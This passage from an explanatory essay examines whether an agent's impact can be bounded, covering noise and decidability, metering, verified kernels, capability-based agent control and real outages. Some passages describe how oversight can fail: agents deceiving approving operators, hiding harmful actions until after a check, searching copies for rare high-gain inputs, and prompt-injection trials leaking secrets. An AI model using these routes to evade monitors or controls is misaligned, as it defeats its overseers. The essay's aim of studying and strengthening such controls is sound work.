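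The second search is useful to an overseer who wants to keep a system away from a dangerous state. When it succeeds, it finds a region that contains the starting state but not the dangerous one, and that no step leaves even with an error of up to ε. This region is a certificate of safety with a margin. Unlike with programs in general, the overseer can confirm every case of safety that has a margin, whether or not the system as a whole is robust. In the remaining safe cases, the dangerous state is out of reach only if there is no noise at all, and it would be reasonable to treat these as unsafe.

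But noise doesn't make every question decidable. Asarin and Bouajjani show that no procedure can confirm every case in which a system can reach a state under arbitrarily small errors. They also cite Thomas Henzinger's result that reachability stays undecidable in a model that allows small perturbations of the trajectory. *Noisy Turing Machines* is about random errors, such as those that affect computers aboard spacecraft. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), Asarin and Collins found that the power of machines with small random errors corresponds to Π₂, a level above the halting problem. The survey also describes a proof that certain differential equations can simulate Turing machines despite disturbances, provided their quantities can grow without limit.

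Braverman and colleagues explain that the last example isn't a threat in practice because a system whose quantities can grow without limit has infinite memory. They define a closed system's memory as the most information it can carry from one moment to the next. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε, the memory is about log₂(1/ε) bits, so a dial accurate to one part in a million can store about 20 bits. They postulate that a system with s bits of memory can only solve problems that a computer could solve with memory polynomial in s, even if the system runs forever.

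This is a postulate about physics, but there are proofs for some noisy systems. If ε is the scale of the noise, an algorithm can compute these systems' long-run statistics with memory polynomial in log(1/ε) and the logarithm of the number of digits required. A companion paper, *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015), shows that any such algorithm needs memory at least proportional to log(1/ε).

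Noise therefore turns an infinite memory into a finite one, but this helps the reply less than it might seem, because engineers design digital hardware to suppress noise. A circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, with a gap between them, and corrects small errors before they accumulate. Each bit has its own component, so a chip can have billions of reliable bits even if every component is fairly inaccurate.

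Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, gives a mathematical version of this. Blanc stores a tape as a number in base 4, using the digits 1 and 3 for symbols and 0 for blanks. Any two different configurations of a machine with S cells are then at least 4^−(S+1) apart. This gap absorbs small errors, so the noisy system still carries out the machine's computation correctly.

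The construction needs errors below 2^−(9S), or about 10^−271 for S = 100 cells, so it isn't a practical design for hardware. But it shows that robust systems can do a great deal of computing. Blanc proves that reachability for systems that tolerate this much noise is PSPACE-complete, so every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it. Reachability is therefore decidable for these systems, but it is still as hard as checking a computer with finite memory.

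### What the reply establishes

In a finite world, a keystroke cannot have infinite gain. If the system's size is known, a procedure can also, in principle, find the bound on the keystroke's effects. The problem is undecidable only when a certificate has to cover machines of unlimited size, and an overseer can avoid this by setting a maximum size.

The reply is much weaker against the claim that certifying a useful bound takes too much computation. A checker that accepts any program and never errs must sometimes work for about as long as the program is allowed to run, and even a device with 1,024 bytes of memory has too many states to check one by one. Bounds that need no checking, such as the world's supply of electricity, are too large to help an overseer assess a particular agent. These difficulties apply to checkers that must handle any system or program they are given, so an engineer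 may still be able to avoid them by choosing a system whose bound is easy to prove.

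## The reply that bounds can be designed in and proved

Engineers who want a bound can build a system whose bound they can prove, and refuse to connect anything else to it. Similarly, they can calculate the strength of a bridge made from standard beams, even though nobody can calculate the strength of an arbitrary heap of steel. On this view, engineers don't need a method that can determine the bounds of every possible program, which is what Rice's theorem rules out.

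Pérez-Acle, who proved several of the impossibility results above, also proved one that supports this reply. Suppose a gatekeeper may admit any program in a set P, and must admit the programs in a smaller set O because people need them. The gatekeeper doesn't have to recognise P exactly. Any set A will do, provided that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. The *admission theorem* states that a gatekeeper who always reaches a decision can succeed exactly when some decidable set A lies in this range. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable A is enough.

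No procedure can confirm every program with a gain of at most G, so a gatekeeper that has to admit all of them has an impossible task. But if a bank needs only 40 programs, its gatekeeper can admit just those 40, once someone has proved a bound for each. The theorem is easy to prove, since a gatekeeper that always decides is a decision procedure for whatever set it admits. It is useful in practice because a designer only has to ask whether a checker accepts the programs people need.

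Pérez-Acle tested how many safe programs such a gatekeeper might reject by applying a crude rule, "admit only machines that contain no forbidden action", to tiny machines for which exact answers are available. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. In practice the share rejected can be smaller, because programmers who know the rule can write their programs to satisfy it.

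### Metering

Metering gives each computation a fixed budget and stops it when the budget runs out. Ethereum, a network of computers that runs programs for anyone who pays, meters every transaction. Each kind of operation uses up units called gas. The sender sets the most gas the transaction may use and pays for the gas it uses. If the gas runs out, the network stops the program and undoes its changes, but keeps the fee. Nobody has to predict whether the program would have stopped by itself. If every step uses at least one unit, a program with a limit of a million units can run for at most a million steps.

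This bound depends on each operation's price reflecting the work it causes. In 2016 attackers slowed Ethereum down with operations priced too low for the work they caused, and its developers had to raise several prices. The bound also covers only computation. A transaction with a few thousand steps can transfer all the money that a program controls, so an overseer who measures impact in dollars lost needs a separate limit on transfers.

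Budgets for single requests may not limit the total. Suppose a server receives 1,000 requests and allows each one at most 10^6 steps. Together they cost at most 10^9 steps. But if each request triggers on average k others, and every new request gets a fresh budget, the first 1,000 lead to 1,000k more, which lead to 1,000k² more, and so on. The expected total is then at most

10^9 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 10^9 / (1 − k)

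when k is less than 1. This is 2 billion steps for k = 0.5, 10 billion for k = 0.9 and 100 billion for k = 0.99. When k is 1 or more the sum has no finite limit, even though every request stays within its budget.

An average is also weaker than a guarantee, because an adversary can choose the requests that trigger the most others. In a safer design, the steps used by a triggered request count against the budget of the request that triggered it. Ethereum does this when one program calls another, by running the second program on gas taken from the first program's supply. The 1,000 requests and all the requests they trigger then take at most 10^9 steps in total, whatever k is.

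### Feedback between certified parts

The factor 1/(1 − k) also appears in the small-gain theorem. Take two systems with gains γ₁ and γ₂, each of which feeds its output to the other, and let an outside signal u enter the first. The first system's input, e, is u plus whatever comes back from the second. Going once round the loop multiplies the size of a signal by at most γ₁γ₂, so

‖e‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + γ₁γ₂‖e‖

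If γ₁γ₂ is less than 1, rearranging gives ‖e‖ ≤ ‖u‖/(1 − γ₁γ₂). The full proof applies this step to the signals up to each moment, which avoids assuming that e stays finite.

If the gains are 0.5 and 1.2, their product is 0.6, and e is at most 2.5 times as large as u, even though the second system amplifies its input. If the gains are 0.9 and 1.2, their product is 1.08, and the theorem gives no bound.

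Failing the test doesn't prove that a loop is unstable. Each gain is the most that one system can amplify any signal, and the signals that one system amplifies most may not be the ones that the other does. If one system passes only slow signals and the other only fast ones, almost nothing gets round the loop, however large the product of the gains. An engineer whose loop fails the test can look for a sharper proof or reduce one of the gains. Lowering 0.9 to 0.8 brings the product down to 0.96, which restores a bound, but e could then be 25 times as large as u.

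### Restricted languages

A designer can also limit what programs can express. Linux lets administrators extend its kernel, the core of the operating system, with small programs in a language called eBPF. A faulty program could crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks each one before it runs. The verifier starts from the first instruction, follows every possible path, and tracks what each register could contain (Linux kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*). The verifier checks that the program uses memory safely and terminates on every input (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026, *Keel*).

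The verifier used to reject any program with a loop. Since Linux 5.3, it has accepted loops that it can follow to the end, according to the reference site eBPF Docs. *bpf design QA* gives a limit of one million instructions for the whole analysis. A loop with 20 instructions and a few branches that runs 100 times counts as a few thousand. The verifier rejects any program it can't finish analyzing within the limit, so the set of accepted programs is decidable, as the admission theorem requires.

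Some of the rejected programs are safe. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes and the second takes up at most the remaining 800 − u, so both always fit. But the verifier treats u and 800 − u as unrelated numbers between 0 and 800, adds their ranges, calculates that the program might write as far as byte 1,600, and rejects it.

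With *proof-carrying code*, the user supplies a proof that the program is safe, and the kernel only has to check it. The proof for this example has 33 steps and fits in 852 bytes. Relying on such proofs moves the risk to the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an existing checker and showed that forged proofs could make the kernel accept unsafe programs. They then built Keel, a checker with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs and that its time and memory use grow no faster than the length of its input. On 1,891 test proofs, Keel accepted everything the old checker accepted and 16 more. Keel still relies on the C compiler and on the part of the verifier that works out what needs proving.

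A bigger weakness is the code that verified programs can call. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, counted 249 "helper" functions in one version of Linux. The verifier doesn't check these functions, which are ordinary kernel code, and over a third of them call at least 500 other functions. Jia and colleagues wrote an eBPF program that passed the verifier and ran for 800 seconds, and calculated that a similar program could run for millions of years.

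Their program nested calls to a helper that repeats a piece of code, which multiplies the number of rounds. Three nested loops of a million rounds each run 10^18 rounds in total, which takes about 32 years at a billion rounds per second. A fourth loop would extend this to 32 million years. The verifier correctly established that the program terminates, but the bound this implies on its running time is too large to be useful.

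Proving termination is not enough, even with a better verifier, because a program can terminate and still take far too long. *BeePL* (Priya, 2025), for example, presents a language for eBPF programs with a proof that every program its type system accepts will terminate. Jia and colleagues would instead combine a safe programming language with timers that stop any program that overruns. *Exploring Static and Dynamic Safety for Safe, Expressive, and Fast Kernel Extensions* (2026) similarly adds forced termination to eBPF to guarantee a limit on running time.

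### Worst-case execution time

Aviation engineers need to know how long their software can take, because a flight-control computer that responds late can be as dangerous as one that responds wrongly. They use tools that calculate an upper bound on a program's running time, usually as follows:

1. The tool divides the program into blocks of instructions without branches.
2. It works out the most times each loop can repeat, or asks the programmer for a limit.
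3. It uses a model of the processor to find the most clock cycles that each block can take.
4. It finds the path through the blocks with the largest total.

If a loop repeats at most 50 times, with at most 200 cycles per repetition, and the rest of the program takes at most 1,000 cycles, the bound is 11,000 cycles. On a processor that runs at 100 million cycles per second, this is 0.11 milliseconds. The bound is usually higher than any running time engineers observe, because the tool has to assume that every memory access is slow unless it can prove otherwise. Airbus used a tool of this kind, called aiT, on flight-control software for the A380.

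The tool doesn't have to analyse every program, so Pérez-Acle's result that an infallible checker must sometimes work for as long as the program may run isn't an obstacle here. Programmers in this field avoid constructions that would make the tool reject a program, such as loops with no fixed limit. The bound holds only if the model of the processor is accurate and nothing else delays the program. This is hard to ensure when several processor cores compete for the same memory.

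### Isolation

Isolation sets the gain to zero for one kind of influence, much as a wall in a cellular automaton blocks a distant change. The seL4 kernel isolates programs on the same computer from one another. Heiser (2026) describes the central proof, which shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. Further proofs cover confidentiality, meaning that one program can't learn another's secrets through the kernel.

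As *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) explains, the confidentiality proof relies on a scheduler that gives each group of programs fixed time slices in rotation. The proof rules out leaks through stored data that the kernel knows about, but doesn't address timing. For example, a program may be able to slow another down by filling a cache they share, and the pattern of delays can carry a message.

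seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the hardware has channels missing from the model, so the conclusion holds only for the channels in the model. Devices that write directly to memory also need verified drivers, or a verified component that checks what the drivers do. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists timing protection and multicore processors as work in progress.

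A one-way network link is simpler. It is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Power plant operators use these links to send readings to an office network. Nobody in the office can send a command back through the link, whatever software they run, because their end has no transmitter. The argument depends only on the hardware, but it assumes that the link is the only connection, and an engineer who carries a laptop or a memory stick into the plant breaks that assumption.

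### AI systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. Developers would start from a small set of operations with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. The first property Melo and colleagues want is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers halts. To keep this guarantee when the network runs in a loop as an agent, they would add a counter that covers the whole loop, or build the network so that after a set number of steps it can only output a signal that ends the run.

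If a network always halts, a second program, which Melo and colleagues call a judge, can inspect every output before it takes effect. When the judge rejects an output, the system sends a fixed, approved output instead, so everything it sends satisfies the judge and nobody has to analyse the network. They accept that writing the judge is then the hard part, and that halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee that the system is aligned.

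A judge that approved only outputs with small effects would provide an amplification bound. This is feasible if the outputs are thermostat settings. If they are programs for another computer, the judge has to predict what those programs will do. Rice's theorem rules this out in general, so the judge would have to reject most of them.

### Limiting an agent's effects

Two proposals from 2026 let an agent's programs perform any computation but restrict what they can do to the world. The first, *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026), separates computing from acting. The agent's programming language has no instruction for sending an email or changing a database. A program can only produce a request that names an action, a target and the details. A separate system checks the request against a policy and then carries it out, refuses it or refers it to a person. Every such check can finish because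 it only has to answer a question about a short piece of data, such as whether an address is on the approved list, regardless of which program produced the request.

McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, argues that monitoring most of an agent's actions isn't enough. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and the agent takes 100 independent actions, the chance that at least one goes unmonitored is 63%. *Intent-Driven Computing*, McCann's second paper, tests the design on a simulated refund agent. The agent handled 200 customer requests and made 847 requests of its own. The system allowed 423 of these, refused 312 and referred 112 to a person. Each check took about half a millisecond.

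The design ensures that a policy applies to every action, but effects are bounded only if the policy is right. A limit on each refund, for example, doesn't cap the total without a counter like the one described earlier. *Intent-Driven Computing* acknowledges that an agent can carry out a harmful plan if the policy allows each of its actions. A policy might allow the request "run this program on that server", which is easy to check but gives the agent a universal machine outside the system's control. Developers would also have to rebuild most existing agents, because their programs mix computing with acting.

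The second proposal comes from academic researchers. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes its programs in a safe subset of the language Scala. To open a file or contact a website, a program needs a *capability*, a value that it can't forge. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code could use, and rejects violations before the program runs. Secret data come in a wrapper, and only code with no capabilities can process what's inside. An agent can therefore have a secret report summarised, but can't send the summary to anyone who lacks permission to see it.

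Odersky and colleagues tested two AI models on a software project that contained secrets. Each model faced 131 trials, of which 120 paired one of 12 ordinary tasks with one of 10 attempts to plant malicious instructions, and 11 were direct attempts to obtain the secrets. Neither model revealed any secret with the wrapper. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The restrictions did little harm to performance. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tools, while on a software-repair benchmark MiniMax M2.5 scored 1.7 points lower.

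These trials tested whether models leak secrets in practice, not how well the compiler would withstand a model that searched it for bugs. Odersky and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing, and note that once an agent starts an external command, the guarantee is only as good as the list of permitted commands. The capabilities they describe control which effects a program can have but not how often, so a program with permission to write to a folder may write to it a million times. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a related proposal, points out that type systems can enforce resource limits too.

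Both designs control access well, and they avoid Rice's theorem legitimately, because neither has to predict what an arbitrary program will do. To get a value of γ, a designer also has to add a meter that counts effects and prevent permitted actions from reaching general-purpose computers.

### What certificates leave out

Critics can object that a system built from certified parts may not itself be certified. Suppose two mail servers are each certified to send at most two messages for each one they receive. If each forwards its mail to the other, one message becomes two, then four, then eight. Defenders answer that the combination must be certified too. This loop would fail the small-gain theorem's condition, because the product of the gains is 4 and the theorem requires it to be below 1. A shared budget would stop the loop.

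For software, the research group behind the seL4 proofs, Trustworthy Systems, built a framework that takes the code of every component, states each theorem the whole system needs, and combines the separate proofs into one. This is a good answer when one organisation knows all the parts, but it fails if someone can later connect a new part without redoing the proof.

Designers may also not know which parts are programmable. Dullien argues in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that sending input to any software is a form of programming, because each input changes the software's state in a predictable way. Normally the sender can reach only the states the designer intended. But a bug or hardware fault can put the computer into a state with no intended meaning. The software keeps applying its usual rules to that state, and the sender's inputs act as instructions for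 a computer that nobody meant to build.

Security researchers call this a *weird machine*, a term that *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) credits to Sergey Bratus. The paper lists examples in the tables that programs use to recover from errors, in a standard format for program files, and in the way small devices handle interruptions. Designers generally meant these components to read data or respond to signals. To demonstrate how powerful such a component is, researchers often show that it can carry out any computation. An overseer who lists a system's programmable parts and meters only those could therefore miss some.

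Dullien also gives the defenders' best answer, that some designs provably resist this. He compares two versions of a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each protected by a password, and imagines an attacker who can change any one bit of its stored data at any moment. If the server keeps its data in a plain list, changing a bit helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra guesses would, out of over 4 billion possible passwords. The version with a more efficient data structure isn't safe. A simpler design can therefore be worth some loss of efficiency, but Dullien warns that such proofs are extremely difficult for complex systems. Proofs like seL4's help in a different way, by ruling out whole classes of bugs that attackers use to reach unintended states.

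None of these proofs covers people or outside networks. An agent that can send only one short email might persuade its reader to run a program, change a policy or connect two systems that were supposed to stay apart. Defenders can extend the certificate to some effects that depend on people. If an operator has to approve certain actions, software can limit the approvals to 20 a day, and the bound holds even if the agent deceives the operator every time. Software can also limit the number and length of messages that leave the system. But no certificate covers what the recipients do next, and defenders can fairly reply that a bridge's certificate doesn't cover what drivers do after crossing it.

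### The conditional guarantee

These methods together support a conditional guarantee. Draw a boundary around a set of machines. Suppose that engineers have certified a gain of γ for everything inside it, including all feedback between the parts, and that the assumptions of their proofs hold. Then

impact inside the boundary ≤ γ × resources + β

and a cap on the agent's resources once again limits its impact there.

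For example, a waterworks might charge an agent one cent for each request to its control computer. Each request gets a million steps, which it shares with any further requests it triggers. A meter on the valves lets it release at most 10 litres of water. This gives a γ of 1,000 litres per dollar. An agent with a 5-dollar budget can release at most 5,000 litres, whatever programs it sends, and halving the budget halves the limit. The control computer can still be a universal machine, because the guarantee depends on the meters, not on predicting what the programs will do.

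If each request may also send one message to an outside network, the same 5 dollars buys 500 messages. The certificate limits how many messages leave the waterworks, but not their effects elsewhere.

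## Whether extreme amplification is rare in practice

People disagree about how likely a message from the waterworks is to have a very large effect once it reaches the uncertified environment outside. Those who think this hardly ever happens argue that the programs in the undecidability proofs are contrived, and that most software does roughly what its authors intended and is successfully analysed by engineers every day. Critics reply that an agent that searches for effective actions will tend to find the unusual inputs that a study of typical ones leaves out.

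### Random programs

Pérez-Acle tested how often random programs defeat a simple safety check. The programs run on a small machine that stores whole numbers in a few registers, and their instructions include copying a number, adding 1, jumping to another instruction and opening a safe. Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, or 2.2 million in all. The check ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if the safe was still shut.

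Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of these opened the safe almost at once. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step check missed 30.2%, a 16-step check missed 2.9% and a 32-step check missed 0.2%. Across the whole sample, a 64-step check missed two programs, and checks of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer programs needed longer checks. It took 3 steps for 99% of the shortest unsafe programs to open the safe, and 21 steps for 99% of the longest.

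These error rates may be too low, because Pérez-Acle could count errors only where the right answer was known, and so left out the programs that no method could settle. Those would include any program that opens the safe only after the longest simulation ends. The programs were also generated at random, so they were not especially likely to delay opening the safe, whereas someone who wanted to hide a harmful action would schedule it for after the check.

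Longer checks did not remove one kind of error. Pérez-Acle also tested whether a program's published output depends on a secret, by running the program once with each value of the secret and comparing the outputs so far. At every length of check from 64 to 4,096 steps, this test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the program's length. It rejected 5,433 of them after 1,024 steps and 5,434 after 4,096. The wrongly rejected programs all publish the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. For example, if a program publishes a 7 every three steps in one run and every four steps in the other, then after 1,200 steps one run has published 400 sevens and the other 300, and the gap keeps growing. An overseer who measures impact by comparing the world with what would have happened otherwise could make the same mistake if an action changes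 only the speed of an endless process.

The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle wrote eight such programs, with different deadlines, for each of seven fast checkers. One checker searched the code for the forbidden instruction, another judged programs by their length, and another flipped a coin. All seven were wrong about all eight of their programs. The program that tests Goldbach's conjecture also passed every check of up to a million steps, by which time it had examined every even number up to 2,000,004. A similar program, which opens the safe if it finds a square of one million or more, failed at step 1,001.

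Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty is "adversarial, not typical", but warns that a different way of sampling programs would give different rates.

### Why the sampling matters

One theorem seems to show that even the halting problem is almost always easy. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013, first published in 2006), Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that a fast algorithm settles the halting problem for a share of n-state Turing machine programs that approaches 100% as n grows. The machines they consider have a tape with a left end, and if the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation stops.

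The proof relies on a random walk. In a program with a large number n of states, each early step almost always leads to a state that the program hasn't used before. Half of all programs in this position move the head left and half move it right, so each of these early moves is like a coin toss. A head moving this way eventually falls off the left end of the tape with probability one. The algorithm therefore runs the program until the head falls off, the program halts or a state repeats, which takes at most n steps. It fails to give an answer only if a state repeats.

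The typical program in this theorem falls off the tape before it does anything interesting. The share of programs that the algorithm settles approaches 100% slowly as the number of states grows. By a rough calculation from the random walk, the algorithm settles about 92% of programs with 10,000 states and 99% of programs with roughly 50 million.

If the tape is endless in both directions, the head can't fall off and the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov then have a much weaker result, which holds for any kind of tape. Each of a program's 2n rules avoids the halting state with probability n/(n + 1), so the share of programs in which every rule avoids it is

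(n/(n + 1))^(2n) → 1/e² ≈ 13.5%

These programs never halt, and an algorithm can recognise them by reading their rules. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, say it is still open whether an algorithm can decide halting for almost all programs on a two-way tape.

Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that such results depend on details that nobody normally cares about. For example, far more texts fail to compile as C++ than compile. If we count the texts that fail as programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program does nothing, and the useful ones make up a vanishingly small share.

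How rare hard cases appear also depends on how programs are numbered. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set *almost decidable* if a procedure can recognise a collection that contains nearly all cases and settle every case in it. Spreading out a hard problem's cases can give it this property. For example, one numbering gives the k-th program the number 2^k and assigns every other number to a program that halts immediately. All the hard cases remain, but only about 30 of the first billion numbers belong to the original programs.

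Bienvenu and colleagues rule out this trick by considering only *optimal* languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. Spreading out the programs makes them too long to meet this condition. For an optimal language, they prove that every algorithm for the halting problem fails on more than some fixed share of the programs of up to n bits, once n is large enough.

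The proof counts the programs of up to n bits that halt. In an optimal language, this number takes about n bits to describe. An algorithm that failed on only one program in 2^d would give the number to within about 2^(n−d), and about n − d more bits would then be enough to specify it exactly. If d could grow without limit, this description would eventually be shorter than the number requires, so the share of failures can't shrink to zero. The theorem doesn't give the size of that share, and one program in 10^30 would satisfy it. It refutes the claim that hard cases always become negligible, but it doesn't show that they are common.

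None of these sampling methods describes the messages real computers receive, because people don't send servers random bits. An overseer needs to know which messages senders actually choose, and some senders will choose messages for their effects.

### What a search is worth

Suppose one input in a million has a gain of 10^6 and all the others have a gain of 1. The average gain is then

(1 × 10^6 + 999,999 × 1) / 10^6 ≈ 2

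If about one input in a million has a gain of 10^6 and the rest have a gain of 1, an overseer who tries 1,000 inputs at random has a 99.9% chance of seeing only gains of 1. But an agent that knows the rare input gets a gain of 10^6 every time it uses that input.

The agent first has to find the input, which can take a lot of resources. If each attempt uses one unit and the agent has to try inputs at random in the real environment, it needs a million attempts on average. By the time it succeeds, it has used about a million units and caused about two million units of impact, so its overall gain is still about 2. A resource cap works well during this search. If the agent then sends the rare input another 1,000 times, its overall gain rises to about 1,000.

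The cap is much weaker if the agent can search outside the real environment, where its budget doesn't apply. It might read the software's code, experiment on a copy or learn about the input from someone who has already found it. Twenty bits are enough to identify one input among a million, so whoever found it can easily pass it on.

Internet measurements show a similar pattern. Middleboxes are devices that inspect the traffic passing through a network, often to block certain websites. Some answer a short message with a much longer one, which attackers can exploit to flood other people's computers with traffic. In *Weaponizing Middleboxes for TCP Reflected Amplification* (2021), Bock, Alaraj and colleagues searched for messages that provoke large replies, using an algorithm that repeatedly varies its most successful attempts, and then tested those messages across the internet.

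In one scan, 337 million addresses returned a total of 105 gigabytes in reply to probes of 149 bytes each, an average gain of about 2.1. The 100,000 addresses with the largest replies, only 0.03% of the total, sent half the data, with an average gain of about 3,500. Some addresses had gains above 700,000. Reply size also depended heavily on the probe's content. When the researchers sent the same kind of probe with no content, the top 100,000 addresses returned 0.06 gigabytes instead of 52.

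Bock and colleagues call the gain technically infinite in a few cases, because a device that has received a fixed number of bytes goes on sending traffic indefinitely. They found 19 addresses that sent data continuously. The likely cause is a network fault that keeps sending a message round a loop and triggers a new reply each time. One device kept sending to the researchers' computer for about six days, despite their attempts to stop it, and they think it stopped only because the loop eventually lost a packet.

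When the researchers also triggered that device from a second computer, it divided its traffic equally between the two. The total did not increase, probably because the device was already using the full capacity of its connection. The researchers also sent five probes instead of one to each of the million addresses with the highest gains. About 46% of the addresses sent exactly five times as much data, but none of the top 100 did. An overseer who multiplied the largest measured gains by an agent's budget would therefore overestimate the total effect. The capacity of these connections belongs in β, as does the world's electricity supply.

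### Worms and faulty updates

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, started spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It fitted into one packet of 404 bytes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within 10 minutes. If its author started it with a single packet, this is a gain of about 23 infected computers per bit. At first the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. After about three minutes, they were sending a total of more than 55 million packets a second.

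The worm's growth then slowed because its own traffic filled the available network connections. Many administrators started to block its packets within an hour, but it had already infected nearly every vulnerable computer, so Moore and colleagues conclude that the filters did nothing to limit its spread. The worm could not infect computers that had installed a patch Microsoft released before the flaw became public.

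The Slammer worm contained no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks and its copies disabled database servers, which disrupted flights, cash machines and an emergency call centre. These effects were large, but there is no sign that the worm's author chose them. Moore and colleagues think the effects would probably have been far more severe if the worm had carried a malicious payload or attacked more widely used software.

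A more recent worm, Shai-Hulud, spread in September 2025 through npm, the main online registry of JavaScript packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained recognisable parts of the worm. A central operator could interrupt this worm's spread because every new copy had to pass through the registry.

Someone with authorised access can affect far more computers than either worm did. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, and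 computers that did not connect during those 78 minutes were unaffected.

The fault survived testing because all the tests used typical inputs. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file format had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the automated tests and in every earlier file, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never needed the missing value, and four earlier releases of this kind worked as expected. One entry in the new file specified something to match in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its data and crashed the computer.

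CrowdStrike describes the file as configuration data, not code. It could still crash computers because a program on each one read it and acted on it. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, but about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, sending each one to a small group of computers first and to more only if those keep working. If the first group has 10,000 computers and a fault appears before the next stage, it can crash at most those 10,000. But a fault that appears only months later will pass through every stage.

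### Outages without a sender

A very large effect can also occur without any input from outside the system. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault disrupted parts of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, for about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the disruption to two copies of a program that updates internet address records. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left the address record for a major database service in Northern Virginia empty, and engineers had to correct it by hand because the automatic system couldn't.

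Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but other failures had already started. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and there were so many to reconnect that attempts expired before they could finish, which added more attempts to the queue. Engineers broke the cycle by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

Later, an automatic health check removed working equipment from service because the network settings for new servers hadn't arrived yet. Although it was a safety mechanism, the check amplified the shortage until engineers switched off part of it. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity the check can remove, which is a form of metering.

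The separation between AWS's regions contained much of the damage. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, although some people had trouble signing in to those regions.

Separation of this kind failed at Microsoft in November 2026. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports the company's preliminary findings. In July, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that handle traffic for its email and office software. The update was released gradually and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, but it contained a fault that appeared only under certain loads. Microsoft had run its load tests on older, weaker hardware, where the fault was less likely to appear.

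Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was then out of service, and an unrelated failure elsewhere had moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, onto the same gateway. As servers stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to the ones that still worked. If 14% of servers are missing, each of the others carries about 16% more traffic, and if 80% are missing, each carries five times as much. Every failure therefore made the next one more likely, and in under two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

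Microsoft divides its infrastructure into separate units, but another fault let the failure spread from one to the next. The outage lasted about 24 hours and affected 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

The gain is hard to calculate for either outage because the trigger was a delay or an unlucky combination of conditions rather than a message with a length in bits. Nobody steered the outages either, but they are still relevant to an overseer because they show that an environment can contain strong feedback that its operators haven't noticed.

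### Short instructions to AI systems

A short instruction to an AI model can also start a large amount of work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

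The gain in joules depends on how much computing the model used for each problem, which can't be worked out from the number of manuscripts. But unlike Slammer's effects, these could be steered, because whoever wrote a prompt chose the problem for which the model then supplied the mathematics.

The research organisation METR measures how much work a model can do by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on largely software-based tasks. If someone takes five minutes to write the instructions for a 27-hour task, a successful run has a gain of more than 300 hours of human work per hour of human effort.

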